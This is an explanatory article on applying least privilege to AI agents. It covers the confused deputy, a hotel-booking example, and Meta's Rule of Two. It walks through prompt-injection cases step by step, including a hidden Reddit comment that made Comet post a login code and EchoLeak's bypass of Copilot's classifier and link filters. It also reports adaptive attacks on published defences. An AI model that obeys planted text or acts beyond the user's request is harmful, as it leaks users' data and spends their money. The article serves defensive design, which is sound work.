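# Least Privilege and Scope Limits for AI Agents That Act on User Requests

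## What does least privilege mean for an AI agent?

Least privilege is the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its current task. Computer scientists developed it for the shared computers of the 1970s, where one faulty or hostile program could ruin other people's files. The rule matters again because people now let AI agents act for them. An agent may read web pages, emails and documents that strangers can write, often while holding its user's logins.

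An AI agent is a language model that chooses steps towards fulfilling a user's request and carries them out with tools. The model produces only text, some of which is a request for the surrounding software to perform an operation, such as reading a message or making a payment. The software performs the operation, known as a tool call, and returns the result to the model as text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. A session is one continuous run of that loop, and everything the agent has read during a session can influence what it does next.

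As Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, a failure in a model that only produces text can misinform the reader, but if the same model has tools that reach email, files, databases or a browser, the same failure can delete a record or send a payment.

Much of what an agent reads is untrusted content, meaning anything that someone other than its user or operator (the organisation that runs it) could have written. This includes incoming email, web pages, shared documents and the comments under an article. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in such content so that the model treats it as an instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. A recruiter's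 system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to that system hides a line in his CV telling the model to pass him. In 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave demonstrated a similar attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent.

Suppose an assistant can use its user's mailbox, a browser and a payment card. The user types, "book the cheapest of the three hotel quotes in my inbox, under €600". Hotel A has quoted €540, hotel B €480 and hotel C €610, so the assistant should book B. But whoever wrote C's message hid instructions in it to forward the user's passport scan and to pay a different account. The assistant has to read all three quotes to find the cheapest, so the hidden text enters the session alongside the user's request.

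### The rule and two companions

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the standard statement of least privilege in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It is one of their eight design principles, and it requires every program and every user to work with the smallest set of privileges that will complete the job. Their main reason was that an accident or error does less harm in a program that can reach less. Investigators also have fewer programs to check when somebody misuses a privilege, because fewer programs hold it.

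Two of the other principles are especially important in practice. Fail-safe defaults means that access starts at nothing and somebody has to grant each permission. If a designer forgets to grant one, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and the designer fixes it. If the system instead allows everything except what a list forbids, a forgotten entry lets people in and may go unnoticed for years. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object against the permissions in force. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted designs that check once and store the result, because permissions can change.

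For the hotel request, under fail-safe defaults, the assistant would start with no access to a mailbox, browser or card and gain only what this booking needs. Complete mediation would require a check before every tool call. In practice, however, Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent typically has uniform access to all its tools, whether or not the current task requires them.

They also explain why it matters whether a language model or conventional software does the checking. A model might refuse unauthorised access 99% of the time (an illustrative figure, not a measurement), and an attacker can look for the other 1%. Unlike a model, conventional software gives the same answer to the same tool call every time and has properties that engineers can sometimes prove.

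### The confused deputy

A program can use its powers for the wrong person even when it has good reason to hold all of them. The classic account is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to its own file in SYSX, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler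 to open the file because it had permission for the directory, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Blocking only the billing file's name would not work either, because SYSX held other sensitive files and more would be added. These rules kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen logical operators. The engineers did add a way for the compiler to declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some of the powers involved had nothing to do with files.

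He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. The general term for this is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. Because people there never have to state which entitlement they are relying on, no one can notice when they rely on the wrong one.

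Miller and colleagues' retelling differs from Hardy's account in a detail that matters for least privilege. In Hardy's account, the compiler needed only the statistics file but its licence covered the whole directory, so a narrower grant would have saved the billing records (though not the statistics file, as he noted). In the retelling, the compiler has to write billing records as part of its job. Trimming its powers would achieve nothing because it needs all of them, and the harm comes from using one for the wrong purpose.

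Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a user who may not write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Miller and colleagues caution that removing ambient authority lets a programmer write a deputy that nobody can confuse, but does not guarantee that the programmer will do so.

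The hotel assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. It gets the account to be paid from a stranger's email and the power to pay from the user's card, and an ordinary payment call does not record that the two came from different sources. The attack is also easier, because whoever wrote hotel C's message needs only the user's email address, whereas Hardy's culprit needed an account at Tymshare and ran the compiler himself.

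It is less clear how far the old remedy applies to language models. The compiler's programmers could attach one authority to the code that wrote statistics and another to the code that wrote debugging output. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's sentence and the hotel's message as one run of text and predicts what comes next. This is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers fixed a similar confusion of commands with data in databases by passing the two separately, so that the database never treats a customer's entry as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

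That argument is based on how present models work, so it may not hold for future ones. Christodorescu and colleagues leave it as an open research question whether anyone can build a capable model that provably keeps instructions and data apart. Even perfect separation would leave a gap, they argue, because data can steer an agent without giving it orders. For example, Hotel C could quote a false price of €450. The assistant would then book C while still following only its user's instructions, because the user asked it to choose which hotel to pay based on emails from three strangers.

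### Why an agent is harder to confine than a program

Saltzer and Schroeder's rule refers to "the job", and for most software somebody knows what the job is before the program runs. Christodorescu and colleagues use Android apps as their comparison. Each app does a fixed set of things. Its developer picks the permissions it needs from the operating system's list, and the user sees them at installation. An outsider can analyse the code to find out why the app requests the user's contacts and whether it needs them for its stated purpose.

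None of those steps has a counterpart in an agent. No developer wrote a program for booking the cheapest of three hotels. The model makes up the steps as it goes, so there is no code to inspect beforehand. The only statement of the job is a sentence the user typed. The user is therefore best placed to write the access rules, but may have no security expertise. Some suppliers leave this work to users. Christodorescu and colleagues quote OpenAI's documentation, which advises people to enable only the connectors (links to outside services) that the current task needs. This is sound advice, but it requires users to work out which services the agent will need before each request.

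Their own example is smaller than the hotel booking and shows how narrow an agent's permissions should be. A user of GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the job is done. The agent needs to open that one page and write in its comment box. It needs nothing else in GitLab or the browser, which may also be logged in to the user's bank. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. For this request, the agent should still have permission to read the page but no longer to write on it.

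The new permissions are hard to work out safely because the session now contains whatever other people have written under issue 745. If a model derives the permissions from everything in the session, those people can influence them. Clearing the session first would be safe, but it would also discard what the agent has learned, which the user may be relying on. Task-specific policies, which software generates for each request, have to deal with this problem as well as the vagueness of ordinary language.

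Complete mediation is hard to apply to the many browser agents that work by clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks is close to useless, because a click at the same spot on the screen may turn a page or confirm a payment. The check has to happen at a point where the operation is still recognisable, such as "pay €480 to hotel B", and existing systems do not always provide such a point.

Large developers still accept the goal. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz and Olive, 2025) makes limited powers one of its three principles, alongside clear human control and observable actions. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison discussed in June 2025, the framework applies the principle to general-purpose agents, which should have only the permissions relevant to the current query. An agent doing creative writing, for example, should be unable to delete files. Díaz and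 Olive call the framework aspirational, so it is better read as a statement of direction than as a description of Google's products at the time.

### Ability, permission and authorisation

Discussions of agents often conflate what an agent can technically do, what it is permitted to do, and what a particular request authorises. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make a similar distinction when they define control over an agent's actions as keeping the agent within user intent, tool privileges and organisational policy.

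An agent's technical ability depends on its tools and logins. The hotel assistant can read every message in the mailbox, send mail to anyone, and charge the card up to its limit. Permission is narrower and comes from a permission policy, a set of rules checked outside the agent's model that allow a tool call, deny it or refer it to someone. Instructing the model not to make large payments does not count as such a rule, because the model may fail to follow the instruction and the payment tool would still work. A permission's scope is the actions, resources and limits it covers. Authorisation is narrower still and lasts only as long as the request.

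Suppose the operator's policy allows the assistant to read and send mail but not delete it, and to make card payments of up to €1,000 to any payee.

| Action | Technically possible | Permitted by the policy | Authorised by the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the three quotes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay hotel B €480 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay hotel A €540 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pay €480 to the account named in C's hidden text | Yes | Yes | No |
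| Forward the passport scan to the attacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delete hotel C's message | Yes | No | No |
| Transfer money from the user's savings account | No | No | No |

Both of the attacker's aims fall in the rows for actions that the policy permits but the user never authorised. The policy is reasonable for a general assistant, since people do email scans and pay new payees less than €1,000, but this user asked only for one booking.

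Hotel A's row involves no attacker. If an assistant misread B's quote and paid A, it would stay under the user's €600 limit and within the operator's rules, but it would still have done something the user did not ask for. A tighter spending cap would not prevent this error or a payment of €480 to the wrong account. The gap between what the rules allow and what the user asked for also leaves room for overreach, where an agent goes beyond the request unprompted, for example by adding a paid breakfast.

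Closing the gap completely would require knowing exactly what the request authorises, which users rarely spell out. If B adds €30 of city tax at checkout, the total of €510 is still the lowest and under €600, and most people would want the assistant to go ahead. If B's booking form asks for a passport number, the request arguably covers providing it, since many hotels require one, but a user might prefer to be asked. A flat ban on sending passport details would stop hotel C's attack but might also block the booking with B. To distinguish the two cases, a rule has to depend on who receives the details and for what purpose.

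## How can a request to summarise a page end in an action?

A request for a summary authorises an agent to read a page and write a few paragraphs about it. In August 2025, Brave described an attack on the Comet browser that began with such a request and ended with Comet posting a login code on a public website.

### The Comet disclosure

Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* how Brave's demonstration worked. The page was a Reddit thread in which one comment contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it. The user, who was logged in to Gmail, pressed Comet's button to summarise the page. Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from the page's text, and the model followed the comment's instructions.

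The agent opened the user's account page at Perplexity and found the email address. It started a login with that address, which made Perplexity email the user a one-time code. It then opened Gmail, read the code, and posted the code and the address as a reply to the original comment. The agent did all this without further input after the user pressed the button, and an attacker could then use the code and address to take over the Perplexity account.

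Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and introduced a first fix two days later, but Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested the flaw was fixed, and Brave published its account on 20 August. After further testing, Brave added a note that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack, and reported it again. These are one company's findings about a competitor, since Brave was developing its own browsing agent, but Brave published the steps and dates.

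Two things went wrong in Comet. The much harder one to fix is that the model took a stranger's comment for part of the user's request. David C doubts that this confusion will ever have a clean fix. Chaikin and Sahib suggest that browsers should separate page content from the user's request more clearly, but Willison (2025), commenting on their post, suspected that nobody could build a safe browser agent of this kind.

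The other fault was that Comet gave the agent more access than the task needed. Summarising an open page requires only the page's text, not a second tab, a mailbox or the ability to post a comment. Yet the agent ran with the user's full privileges on every site where the user was logged in. Browsers normally stop code on one website from reading what the user has open on another, but that protection didn't help here because the agent visited each site as the user, who was allowed to visit them all. If Comet had given the agent only the page's text and a place to write its answer, the same comment could have spoiled the summary, but the agent could not have opened the mailbox.

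Chaikin and Sahib similarly recommend keeping agent functions separate from ordinary browsing, with as few permissions as possible. They ask why a browser should be able to open and send email when the user wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. They also want the browser to ask the user before taking sensitive steps.

Comet had a related problem in 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Zenity Labs planted instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked the agent to deal with the invitation, it read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to an outside server, while still returning the answer the user expected. This time the fix included a hard limit on the agent's powers. TechRadar's *Experts say Perplexity's AI Comet browser can be hijacked* reports that Perplexity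 barred the agent from opening local files whatever its prompt contained, although the user could still open them. Such a rule works even when the model follows planted instructions, but it protects only the resource it names, so a ban on local files does not protect a mailbox in another tab.

### The difference between summarising and acting

A person can judge a summary before doing anything about it, whereas an action takes effect before they can judge it. If the hotel assistant wrongly writes that hotel C is the cheapest, the user can open the three emails and see the mistake, but if it has already paid hotel C, the user has to get the money back.

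*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". On that view, having something outside the model check a payment or comment before it goes through matters more than whether the model can recognise malicious text.

The actions a model can take while summarising a page depend on which tools are switched on, so the user's wording does not settle whether the model will only write text or also act. Comet's user asked for text but was running an agent that could act.

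Users may also fail to notice an action afterwards. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that users tend to look only at an agent's final answer. Most products keep a record of the tool calls, but these records are long and hard to read. A user who receives a sensible summary has little reason to open one.

### Why reading can have side effects

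Letting the agent read but not write during a summary would have blocked the Reddit reply in the Comet attack, but it might not have kept the code secret, because several operations that look like reading also send or change something.

The most common such action is opening a web address. The browser has to send the address to the website, and websites commonly log the addresses people request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that a web address "can carry more than a destination". If a model writes an address that includes the user's passport number, whoever runs the site receives the number as soon as the browser requests the page, even if the page does not exist.

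EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, used this channel. Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails and their organisation's files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, note that it could not send email on its own, so it looked close to read-only. The attack worked in five steps:

1. An outsider sent an employee an email with instructions written to look like ordinary business text.
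2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about internal matters, and Copilot retrieved the email along with confidential material.
3. The model followed the email and put an image in its answer. The image's web address contained some of the confidential data.
4. The employee's software displayed the answer and automatically requested the image.
5. The request delivered the data to the outsider's server.

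The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. At most, the answer appeared to contain a broken image.

Microsoft had protections against several of these steps. A classifier checked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the software loaded images only from approved sites. The attackers worded their email to pass the classifier, wrote the link in a form that the filter missed, and sent the image request through an approved Microsoft service that forwarded it.

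Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, rating it 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". The researchers objected that an email from a stranger, which deserves very little privilege, could affect what happened to an organisation's private data.

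In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's software displayed Copilot's answer. Displaying an answer is not a tool call, so a permission policy that checks only tool calls could have approved every search Copilot made and still missed the leak. A designer who wants complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every access gets a check, also has to check whatever the surrounding software does with the model's text.

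*OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) had already described the same use of images in ChatGPT, where OpenAI had just added a check on whether an image was safe to load. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) described a version in workplace chat. Programs such as Slack fetch any address in a message to show a preview, so an agent that posts an address can leak data before anyone clicks on it. By the time of EchoLeak, Willison had seen leaks of this kind in a dozen products.

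OpenAI now treats these requests as possible disclosures. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check for whether the agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, the system either shows the user the information for approval or blocks the request. The check covers searches as well as page visits, which is sensible because a search query also sends information to a third party.

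Other side effects stay inside the user's own accounts. Some agents save notes to a memory that later sessions load. An article in SC Media, by a practitioner at the security company Sophos, compares a poisoned memory entry to a backdoor that opens in every session. An agent that saves such an entry while summarising a page has changed how it will act in later sessions, although nothing has left the computer. Opening an email can also mark it as read, and people use that mark to decide what still needs their attention.

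Making a summary fully read-only therefore takes more than removing "send" and "delete". The model would receive the text and return an answer, but it could not fetch a URL it had written or access lasting memory. The software would display the answer without loading anything from outside. This is feasible for a page that is already open, but harder for a research task in which the agent has to find its own sources, because every page it visits requires a request.

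### When the summary itself misleads

Even a summary with no side effects can do harm, because someone may act on it. If hotel C's hidden text makes the assistant report a price of €450, the user may then book the hotel themselves. No permission policy would prevent this, since the agent has only written text.

Dziemian and colleagues include a case that combines a false summary with a small action. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker has planted instructions in a marketing message for the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack succeeds, the user misses the deadline because they check only the summary, which gives no sign that an email is missing.

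*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks that planted text in the source documents models used to write compliance documents. The attacks succeeded on average 89.7% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate of the five models tested. The source documents were synthetic, and the experiment did not measure how often the models made mistakes without an attack. The risk with Claude Sonnet 5 is much lower, but still too high for someone who signs such documents without reading the source documents.

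Human review still helps because a reader can notice an implausible price or open the original email before a payment goes through. But this protection depends on the reader having a reason to check, and people often ask for a summary because they do not want to read the original.

### How common planted instructions are

Some website owners already try to steer summaries. In 2026, Google published a scan of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. Google searched for known injection phrases, used its Gemini model to sort the matches, and had people review what remained. The sorting was necessary because most matches were articles about prompt injection.

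Many of the genuine cases were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners asked assistants to add useful context to a summary, while others asked them to promote a business over its rivals or tried to drive AI agents away. A few cases were attempts to steal data, and others told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google considered most of these crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners.

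Google did not publish a total. Its only figure for change over time is a 32% rise in detections in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the starting number, readers can't tell whether that means a few dozen more pages or many thousands.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections, and about 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display. The researchers also ran 5,200 trials with 13 models, which complied in up to 8% of cases. Compliance was highest among smaller models that received the page as plain text.

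An agent reading ordinary web pages will therefore seldom encounter an injection, and will usually ignore those it does. This is little reassurance for someone who has connected a mailbox or calendar to an agent, because neither scan covered private messages, which carried the attacks in EchoLeak and the 2026 Comet case. An attacker who has chosen a victim can send them a message instead of waiting for the agent to visit the right page.

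### Why detection and training have not closed the gap

An agent's unneeded permissions would matter less if its model never followed planted instructions. Developers have tried to prevent this by training models to ignore such instructions and by adding detectors that screen what the model reads. Many of these defences looked excellent in their first tests, but most of those tests used a fixed set of known attacks.

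Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some defences targeted jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model, and the rest targeted prompt injection. In the main automated attack on agents, one model wrote a piece of text, saw how the target responded, and revised the text, for up to 800 attempts per scenario. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated agent tasks, such as handling messages and travel bookings.

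These are the results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two columns give the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | How it works | User's tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted content | 73% | 21% | 95% |
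| PromptGuard | Detector | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 39% | 0% | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, so they would have looked perfect in a conventional test. PIGuard held up best against the adaptive attack, but the agent then completed only about half as many of its user's tasks. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, did no better. Fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against it, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people. In the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the automated attack, the people collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated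 attack succeeded in 69%.

These percentages do not predict how often a malicious email would work, because the attacker could try hundreds of versions and see the result of each, including the detector's confidence score. A stranger writing to someone's assistant usually sees none of this, but can practise on a copy of the same product. For a security measure, the fact that an attacker can find a working attack at all, often within a few dozen attempts, matters a great deal.

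Models have improved since then. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They had to carry out each attack and hide it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, which real attackers often would not know.

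An attack success rate per attempt can make a model look safer than it is, because attackers can try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The competition figures are for the same model, but they are not directly comparable because the tasks and attackers differed.

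Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to the question in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026). By then, fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The researchers built a stronger attacker from 16 cooperating agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios. Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attacks in 66% of the scenarios, and the other six models did so in 1% to 10%.

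The attacker's strength mattered as much as the defender's. Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 attempts when older Gemini models ran the attack, but in only 87 scenarios when Argon itself ran it. A developer who tests a new model against older attackers may therefore get a perfect score that does not hold against stronger ones.

This experiment also has limits. The planted instructions asked for harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's vital signs during a tutoring booking. The researchers chose them to test whether a model sticks to its user's request, but a model that follows a harmless instruction might still refuse to send out a passport scan. They also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of the attack succeeded against an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, in 6 of 80 scenarios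 with a limit of 25 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should perhaps not rely only on hardening the model. Google's security team takes a similar view of its office products. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

Detectors and training are still worth having, since they stop crude attacks and make good ones harder to carry out. But they do not yet justify leaving a mailbox open to an agent that only has to summarise a web page. Nasr and colleagues excluded from their automated tests defences in which the agent settles its steps before it reads any untrusted content. In most of their scenarios the attack was bound to fail against such designs, because planted text arrives too late to add a step. However, these designs suit fewer tasks.

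Less evidence exists on how well limits outside the model withstand attackers who adapt. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules, on an agent running a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past Progent did no better, at 2.6%. They tested only one such attack, on one weak model, and describe the result as a single small data point.

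## Which abilities should not be combined in one session?

Planted instructions can make an agent steal data only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could send the data to an attacker. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination and advised users to avoid it entirely.

Removing any one of these three abilities stops the theft, even if the model doesn't recognise the attack. Without access to private data, a hijacked agent has nothing to send. Without untrusted content, the attacker cannot reach the model. Without external communication, the agent may still follow the attacker's instructions and collect the data, but it cannot send it out.

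Users can assemble the trifecta without noticing. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets someone add a mail tool from one supplier and a web tool from another, and neither supplier controls the combination. A single connector can also provide all three abilities. Willison describes one for GitHub, a code-sharing site, that could read public comments from strangers, read private code, and submit proposed changes that exposed what it had read.

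Suppliers have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the agent's ability to send data out. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison calls this the easiest ability to restrict without making an agent much less useful. He praised ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released to personal accounts in June 2026, because it limits outgoing network requests with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Text planted by an attacker can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and distort its answers.

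### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft, but an agent that deletes files or pays the wrong person does harm without disclosing anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, therefore uses broader categories. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
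- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, such as a file, a booking or an account balance. If a request needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session, Meta says the agent should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through "another reliable means of validation".

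Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. In August 2026, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic suggested "defeating the lethal trifecta" as a title for the latest test results on the company's coding agent. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that claim.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new messages, looks through old ones and sends replies. A spam message could tell it to gather private mail and forward it to the attacker. Meta gives three ways to prevent this:

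- With [B] and [C], Email-Bot reads messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends.
- With [A] and [C], it has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment.
- With [A] and [B], it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

Three further examples each restrict a different property:

| Agent | Keeps | What Meta restricts |
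|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | [A] and [B] | A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | [A] and [C] | The browser runs in isolation without the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information beyond the request |
| Internal coding agent | [B] and [C] | A filter admits material according to who wrote it, and people review what the filter wrongly blocks |

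The travel assistant can still book trips because Meta counts a property as absent when controls restrict it enough. In notes on *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher welcomes this approach because it limits what a tool will accept without blocking the tool. However, someone then has to judge whether a restriction is tight enough. The researcher also doubts that the coding agent's filter is practical, since most code changes carry no signature to prove who wrote them.

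Anthropic used a rule like the travel assistant's web rule for Claude's page-fetching tool. The tool could fetch only addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, except that it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that in July 2026 Ayush Paul showed how a hostile website could use that exception to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then removed the exception.

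### Applying the rule to the hotel assistant

The hotel assistant has all three properties: it reads strangers' quotes, has the user's mailbox and card, and can send mail and pay.

Dropping [A] would mean reading mail only from known senders, which rules out quotes from hotels the user has never dealt with. Dropping [B] would take away the inbox and the card. Dropping [C] gives up the least, because the assistant can still read the quotes and recommend hotel B, and the user makes the booking. The assistant could instead keep its payment tool but need the user to confirm each payment or message, which is Meta's fallback.

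Untrusted content [A] and private data [B] are hard to separate in a mailbox. The notes on Meta's rule include the question of how to tell untrusted spam from private email in the same inbox. A tool that searches the whole inbox gives the agent both at once. If ordinary software instead gave the model only the three quotes, the model would still read untrusted content but would not see the passport scan.

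### What counts as a session

Meta counts a session as new when it starts with a fresh context window, which does not contain the earlier session's text. Opening a new chat is not enough if the agent then loads notes or files from the old one, because any poisoned memory entry comes with them. McKerchar points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that planted text can also pass between agents that share a database or exchange messages.

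Contamination can also spread between users through a shared sandbox, the closed-off environment where an agent runs its code. For this reason, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends a new sandbox for every session.

These channels leave a gap if writing to memory does not count as changing state. One session could read a malicious email and save a note, and a later session with the payment card could load that note. Neither session would have broken the rule, yet the attacker's text would have reached the session with the card. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, proposed treating anything an agent writes after reading untrusted content as untrusted too, which closes the gap.

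Meta allows an agent to change properties within a session. It can start with [A] and [C] to browse the web, then make a one-way switch that removes its ability to communicate and gives it access to internal systems. The order matters because an agent that read internal documents first would still have their contents when it went on the web, even if its access had been revoked. Untrusted text also stays in the session once the agent has read it. Software can switch off [C] at any moment, but removing [A] or [B] after the agent has used it requires a fresh session.

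### How to split a task

The hotel booking could run in several sessions, with ordinary software passing information between them:

1. The software takes the three quotes from the inbox and opens a separate reading session for each. A reading session gets one message and has no tools.
2. Each session returns a price, which the software accepts only if it is a number.
3. The software compares €540, €480 and €610 and picks the lowest price under €600, which is hotel B's.
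4. A new session, with the card and a payment tool, books hotel B. It never receives the text of the emails.

The reading sessions have [A] and any private details in the quotes, and the payment session has [B] and [C]. Reading each quote in its own session also prevents hidden text in hotel C's quote from changing the price reported for hotel B. Hotel C can still lie about its own price.

The account to be paid is harder to handle. If a reading session supplies the account number, a fixed format can stop it from carrying an instruction but cannot ensure that it is the right one. Someone posing as hotel B could send their own account number. It would be safer to get the number from a source other than the email, such as a booking site the user already trusts.

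Untrusted text must not reach the session with the card, and private data must not reach a session that browses the open web. A session that looks up reviews of the three hotels needs their names, but not the user's passport number. Passing summaries between sessions is risky because a model that has followed planted instructions can repeat them in its summary. Numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list leave much less room for such instructions.

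*L3M* (2026), a paper on a system for running agents, describes a strict way to separate reading untrusted text from acting on it. An agent that sorts bug reports has to act on pages that anyone can write. Instead of reading a page itself, the agent calls a program that gives the page to a second model with no access to files or the network. The program asks this model whether the page reports a particular kind of fault, converts the reply into one of three words fixed in advance, and returns only that word to the agent.

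Each call therefore gives the page at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence, provided that the call's timing and failures carry no further information. The influence adds up over repeated calls, since ten answers can form 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different sequences. The arrangement also fails if the first agent opens the page itself.

Many tasks need more than a word or a number. *Twin Agent* (2026) has one agent explore the untrusted material and send hints of limited size to another agent, which performs the privileged actions. Designs that separate a planning model from a reading model address the same problem. A larger message can be more useful, but an attacker can also put more in it. The Hacker News commenter knew of no better way to pass on free text than to shorten it and have a person review it, and noted that the reviewer would miss anything encoded invisibly.

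### Objections to counting abilities

Two days after Meta published its rule, Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed it for covering harmful actions as well as theft. But he objected that Meta's diagram labelled each pair of properties "safe", because an agent with [A] and [C] can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] may write to and communicate with systems freely, but only those that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the diagram's label from "safe" to "lower risk".

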